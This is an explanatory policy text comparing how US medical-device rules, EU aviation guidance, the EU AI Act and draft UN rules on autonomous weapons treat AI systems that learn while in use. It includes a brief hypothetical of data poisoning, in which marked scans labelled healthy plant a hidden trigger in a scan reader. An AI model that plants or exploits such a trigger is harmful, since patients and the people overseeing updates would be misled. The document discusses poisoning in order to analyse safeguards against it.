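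## Rules for learning in use in medicine, aviation, weapons and EU law

The naval design by Goodman and colleagues let an operator turn off human approval of new weights. In regulated fields, an operator usually can't make that choice alone. The table compares four sets of rules for systems that change themselves while in use.

| Field | May a system in use change itself? | Who approves the change? | Forgetting and poisoning | Status |
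|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Yes, within a plan fixed in advance | The regulator approves the plan, and the manufacturer tests each update | Poisoning in draft guidance; forgetting only through general testing | In force |
| EU aviation | Guidance covers only models that stay frozen in service | The aviation agency, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | Poisoning as a security risk; forgetting can occur only between releases | Guidance from 2024; specifications proposed in 2025 |
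| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, and changes fixed in advance need no new assessment | The provider or an outside assessor, depending on the product | Poisoning by name; forgetting only through a general duty | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Autonomous weapons | Not if this materially changes the mission, unless a human approves | A human, not further specified | Neither by name | Not binding |

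### Medicine: approving the plan instead of each update

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. This works for a device that changes every few years, but a program that retrains every month would always be under review. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission.

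The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan needs three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and together.

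The intended use has to stay the same. A program authorised to find bleeding in the brain can learn to read images from a new scanner, but it can't start diagnosing tumours under the same plan.

In effect, the FDA approves an update gate and the manufacturer operates it. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that need a person's decision, so the FDA has not ruled out continuous learning. But the manufacturer would have to specify in advance what may change and which tests would stop a bad update. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2025 appear to have been frozen between releases, though its public list of them doesn't show which could learn in use.

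The guidance on plans has no separate rule about forgetting. A manufacturer would detect forgetting only if the protocol included tests of everything the device could do before. In a separate draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed data poisoning among the security threats that makers of AI devices should consider.

### Aviation: approving a frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a stricter approach. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It applies to offline learning, in which the developer finishes training before approval and the model then stays frozen, but not to online learning, in which the model keeps learning during use.

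An applicant for aircraft certification shows that a particular design meets the safety requirements, and every aircraft of that type must match the approved design. An aircraft whose software had changed its own parameters would no longer match that design, and two aircraft flying different routes would soon differ from each other.

An airline can still collect data in flight, and the developer can use that data to train a new version on the ground. The new version is a change to the design. EASA approves major changes, while a design organisation that EASA has vetted can approve minor ones.

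In November 2025, EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They build on this guidance and take the same approach of approving a trained model.

Freezing the model prevents forgetting in flight and stops an attacker from altering the model through what the aircraft's sensors pick up. A new version can still be worse than the last one at some tasks. An attacker could also poison the data that the airline sends back for the next version, so EASA also asks applicants in its guidance to identify security risks specific to machine learning.

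### The EU AI Act: learning with conditions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they go on sale. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. For systems that keep learning, providers must also reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The tool-wear model had such a loop, since its predictions affected which tools the factory measured.

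A provider could break every feedback loop and still have a system that forgets. The two-weight model forgot task A while learning from a correct answer that its own outputs hadn't influenced. Only the general duty of consistent performance covers forgetting. Article 15 is clearer about poisoning, since it requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data.

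Article 43 requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Providers carry out conformity assessments themselves for many of the listed uses, while an outside body often takes part for medical devices and other regulated products.

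A provider can't know in advance which weights a learning system will end up with, so it is unclear what it means to determine a change in advance. The most workable reading is that the provider sets the update procedure and the performance limits beforehand. Proofs that drift stays within bounds exist only in limited cases, so most providers would have to rely on testing each version.

These duties don't yet apply. Amendments to the Act in 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves most rules for aircraft to aviation law.

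### A scan reader under American and European rules

Suppose a company sells hospitals in the United States and the EU a program that flags bleeding in the brain on scans. Every month, the company retrains the program on scans for which radiologists have corrected its readings. Several hospitals then buy a new type of scanner, and the program does poorly on its scans. The company retrains the program and tests the old and new versions on 1,000 scans that show bleeding.

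| Scanner | Scans with bleeding | Old version finds | Updated version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing types | 800 | 760 (95%) | 728 (91%) |
| New type | 200 | 130 (65%) | 186 (93%) |
| All | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 914 (91.4%) |

The updated version finds 24 more cases overall but misses 32 more on the existing scanners. If the company's FDA plan lists retraining for new scanners and sets only an overall pass mark of 90%, the company can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the plan also says that accuracy on any scanner type may fall by no more than one percentage point, the company has to reject the update. The rules therefore protect patients from forgetting only if the plan includes such a limit.

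The same is true in the EU. The update is not a substantial modification if the company described this kind of retraining at the first assessment. The duty of consistent performance would give an assessor a reason to ask for separate results for each scanner, but it doesn't set a figure. That duty will apply to this program from August 2028, and until then EU medical-device law governs the change.

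Now suppose someone at one hospital adds scans that show bleeding, each with a small mark in the corner, and labels them healthy. The updated program learns to ignore bleeding whenever the mark is present. It passes every test in the table because no test scan has the mark. Under Article 15, the company would have to show what it does to prevent and detect such tampering. In the United States, an FDA reviewer could ask about it when examining the plan's rules for collecting data. But an approved plan does not make the attack easier to detect, and a company that followed its plan exactly could still release the poisoned version.

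If the company let each hospital's copy retrain itself overnight, the plan would have to cover that too. The FDA distinguishes between updates that are the same for every device and those adapted to one site. Site-specific updates would keep the poisoned scans from affecting other hospitals, but the company would then have hundreds of versions to test.

### Weapons: the clause on mission parameters

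A weapon may have to act before anyone can check an update. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The group worked by consensus, so a single country could block any sentence.

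The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, directly mentions learning in use. It lists measures by which states "should" keep human judgement and control over lethal autonomous weapons. One is to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, by real-time machine learning or any other means, without human intervention. The word "should" makes this a recommendation rather than a ban. The draft also states that no part of it has consensus until all of it does.

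UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July and a revised report of 3 September. Transcripts of the group's last session show that the clause changed during drafting. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegates discuss a version under which a weapon's mission parameters could not be substantially modified unless a human had "executed or authorized" the change.

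None of the delegates who quoted the clause at that point mentioned machine learning, so the chair had probably already removed the phrase. The clause may be no weaker without it, because it would cover a change made by any method. Denmark also welcomed the removal of words that had limited the clause to weapons "active in an operational context". Without them, the clause could also apply to changes a system makes between missions.

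On 3 September, the chair replaced "substantially" with "material", saying the old word was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. The clause therefore seems to have remained in the report under a new number.

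### The states that objected

The United States told the group that it had been raising concerns about the clause for months and still found it practically and legally problematic. It didn't explain why in that statement. It instead proposed measures such as being able to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack where feasible.

Israel gave a fuller reason, arguing that lawful updates may take place within legal and technical limits set in advance, without a human taking part during the operation. It wanted to replace the condition of human approval with a ban on changes that would violate international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

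China worried that the clause could require constant human control, and that it left no room for a human to give a weapon reliable authorisation in advance. The United Arab Emirates supported the wording. Belgium thought it too loose because "a human" could be anyone, even an employee of the manufacturer, who might approve a new target area that the weapon proposed. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system.

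Israel's argument resembles the reasoning behind the FDA's plans, since in both, people set limits first and the system then changes within them. But before using its plan, a medical manufacturer has to specify the changes, set pass marks and get an outside regulator's approval. Israel's wording would require none of these steps. The only test would be whether the result was lawful, and a commander may not know the result until after the attack.

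Türkiye's reading is easier to reconcile with the clause, because a human still authorises the parameters, but it leaves open how wide those parameters may be. If a human authorised a weapon to search anywhere within 500 kilometres for any military vehicle, the weapon could change its plans a great deal while staying within its parameters.

### What counts as a change to the mission

The clause has a larger gap in how it covers learning. Mission parameters are most naturally things like the type of target, the area and the duration. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack tanks in one valley for two hours. During the mission, the weapon updates its image recogniser, which then starts to classify some lorries as tanks. The mission parameters have not changed, but the weapon will now attack those lorries too.

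A state could argue that the recogniser is part of the target type, because it determines what the weapon treats as a tank. The draft doesn't settle this. A separate measure in the December text addresses the problem more directly. It calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. Such a review could hardly be completed in the middle of a mission, so a strict reading would rule out most learning during missions.

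Several states wanted to adjust that measure too. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Britain preferred the term "material" because legal reviewers know it better. Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about "substantial". Ukraine wanted to keep a separate provision for modified weapons as a safeguard against misuse.

None of these words covers gradual change. If a weapon enlarged its search area by 2% at each of 20 updates, no single step would look material, but the final area would be 49% larger. Each update has to be compared with the parameters that a human last authorised, not with those from the previous update.

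The December draft mentions neither forgetting nor poisoning. Its measure on dataset bias concerns unintended bias, so it wouldn't cover deliberate manipulation by an enemy. In a war, the enemy controls much of what a weapon's sensors detect and can place decoys or repaint vehicles to influence what the weapon learns. The clause on mission parameters could stop some updates based on such manipulation from taking effect without human supervision. But a person who doesn't examine the data behind an update may approve a poisoned one.

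A requirement for traceability would help more. Britain described traceability as the ability to reconstruct where an AI system's data came from and how the system reached its outputs. Investigators would need such records to find out which battlefield images had changed a recogniser. Britain didn't object to keeping traceability where the text tied it to explainability, but suggested mentioning only explainability for clarity. That change could remove an explicit reason for reviewers to ask for the data's history.

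### The Red Cross and weapons with unpredictable effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with humanitarian law, judges autonomous weapons by their effects, not by whether they learn. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges states to keep the ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also wants the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and to be tested in realistic and variable conditions.

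A weapon that learns could pass this test if its users could still anticipate what it would do, while a frozen weapon could fail it, for example in terrain where nobody had tested it. The ICRC told the group that humans must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily control the weapon directly. Of the senses of predictability described earlier, bounded drift and forecastability therefore matter more here than constancy.

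Learning during a mission makes the test much harder to pass. A commander who wants to be 95% confident that a recogniser mistakes a protected vehicle for a target in fewer than 1% of cases needs 299 randomly chosen trials without a mistake. If the recogniser then updates itself, those trials were of an earlier version. An operator could rerun them in simulation, but the results would apply only if the simulated vehicles and surroundings resembled the real ones.

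Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the group's text to require realistic simulations, but Britain wanted them only "when necessary", since other evidence might establish how a weapon would perform.

States also disagreed about how much predictability to demand. Singapore argued that the legal standard is based on the effects expected in advance and doesn't require perfect prediction. Singapore and Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable". The qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves each state to decide how much uncertainty about a learning weapon is acceptable.

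The ICRC regards predictability as necessary but not enough. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change status before a strike than a bus carrying soldiers, which can return to civilian use. This limit would also reduce the harm from a faulty update, because a recogniser would have fewer kinds of object to learn, and they would look less like civilian ones.

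### Where the weapons text stands

The adopted report isn't binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that its elements create no new legal obligations. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the chair says the group recommended that states endorse the elements at their November conference, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made late changes to the text, some of them fundamental. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

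The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

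A weapon that learns in use is still subject to existing humanitarian law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. But no international body approves its updates the way the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the clause on mission parameters is a recommendation that each state may interpret for itself.

### Do limits on learning leave systems out of date?

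Developers can object that rules like EASA's preserve old mistakes. A frozen scan reader will keep missing bleeding on images from a new scanner, and a frozen weapon will keep misreading a new kind of camouflage. If people die because a system couldn't learn, the approval process that prevented it from learning is partly responsible.

The usual reply is that these rules restrict unsupervised updates, but developers can still release new versions. This reply is weaker when the world changes faster than new versions can get through approval.

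Suppose a frozen model loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month after release and is replaced by a new version every six months. On average, it is 1.5 points below its best. A model that keeps learning without supervision might avoid that loss, but suppose it has a 1% chance each month of a bad update that lowers accuracy by 40 points and goes unnoticed for three months. Its average loss is then 0.01 × 3 × 40 = 1.2 points, slightly less than the frozen model's, although its worst months are far worse.

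A plan for tested monthly updates could do better than either rare releases or unsupervised learning. Ageing would cause an average loss of 0.25 points. If the tests stopped nine out of ten bad updates, the rest would add 0.12 points, for a total loss of 0.37. With figures like these, it would be a mistake to ban all changes between rare releases or to allow unsupervised learning. The FDA's approach and Article 43 make tested updates possible, provided that the tests cover old abilities as well as new ones.

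The reply is much weaker when conditions change within hours. If the model lost five points a day, monthly updates would be useless. Singapore gave the group the related example of an air-defence system that may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully. A human can't review new weights in that time either. The system has to rely on what it learned beforehand, or on a range of responses tested and authorised in advance.

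Fast change is also a poor reason to let a weapon learn without human supervision when the enemy is causing the change. An enemy that can alter its camouflage every day can also choose what the weapon learns from it. Operators can't always tell an attack from a real change using the data alone, and a weapon that adapts within minutes leaves them almost no time to find independent evidence. The case for frequent updates is stronger for a program that reads hospital scans, because changes such as a new scanner are usually not attempts to mislead it.
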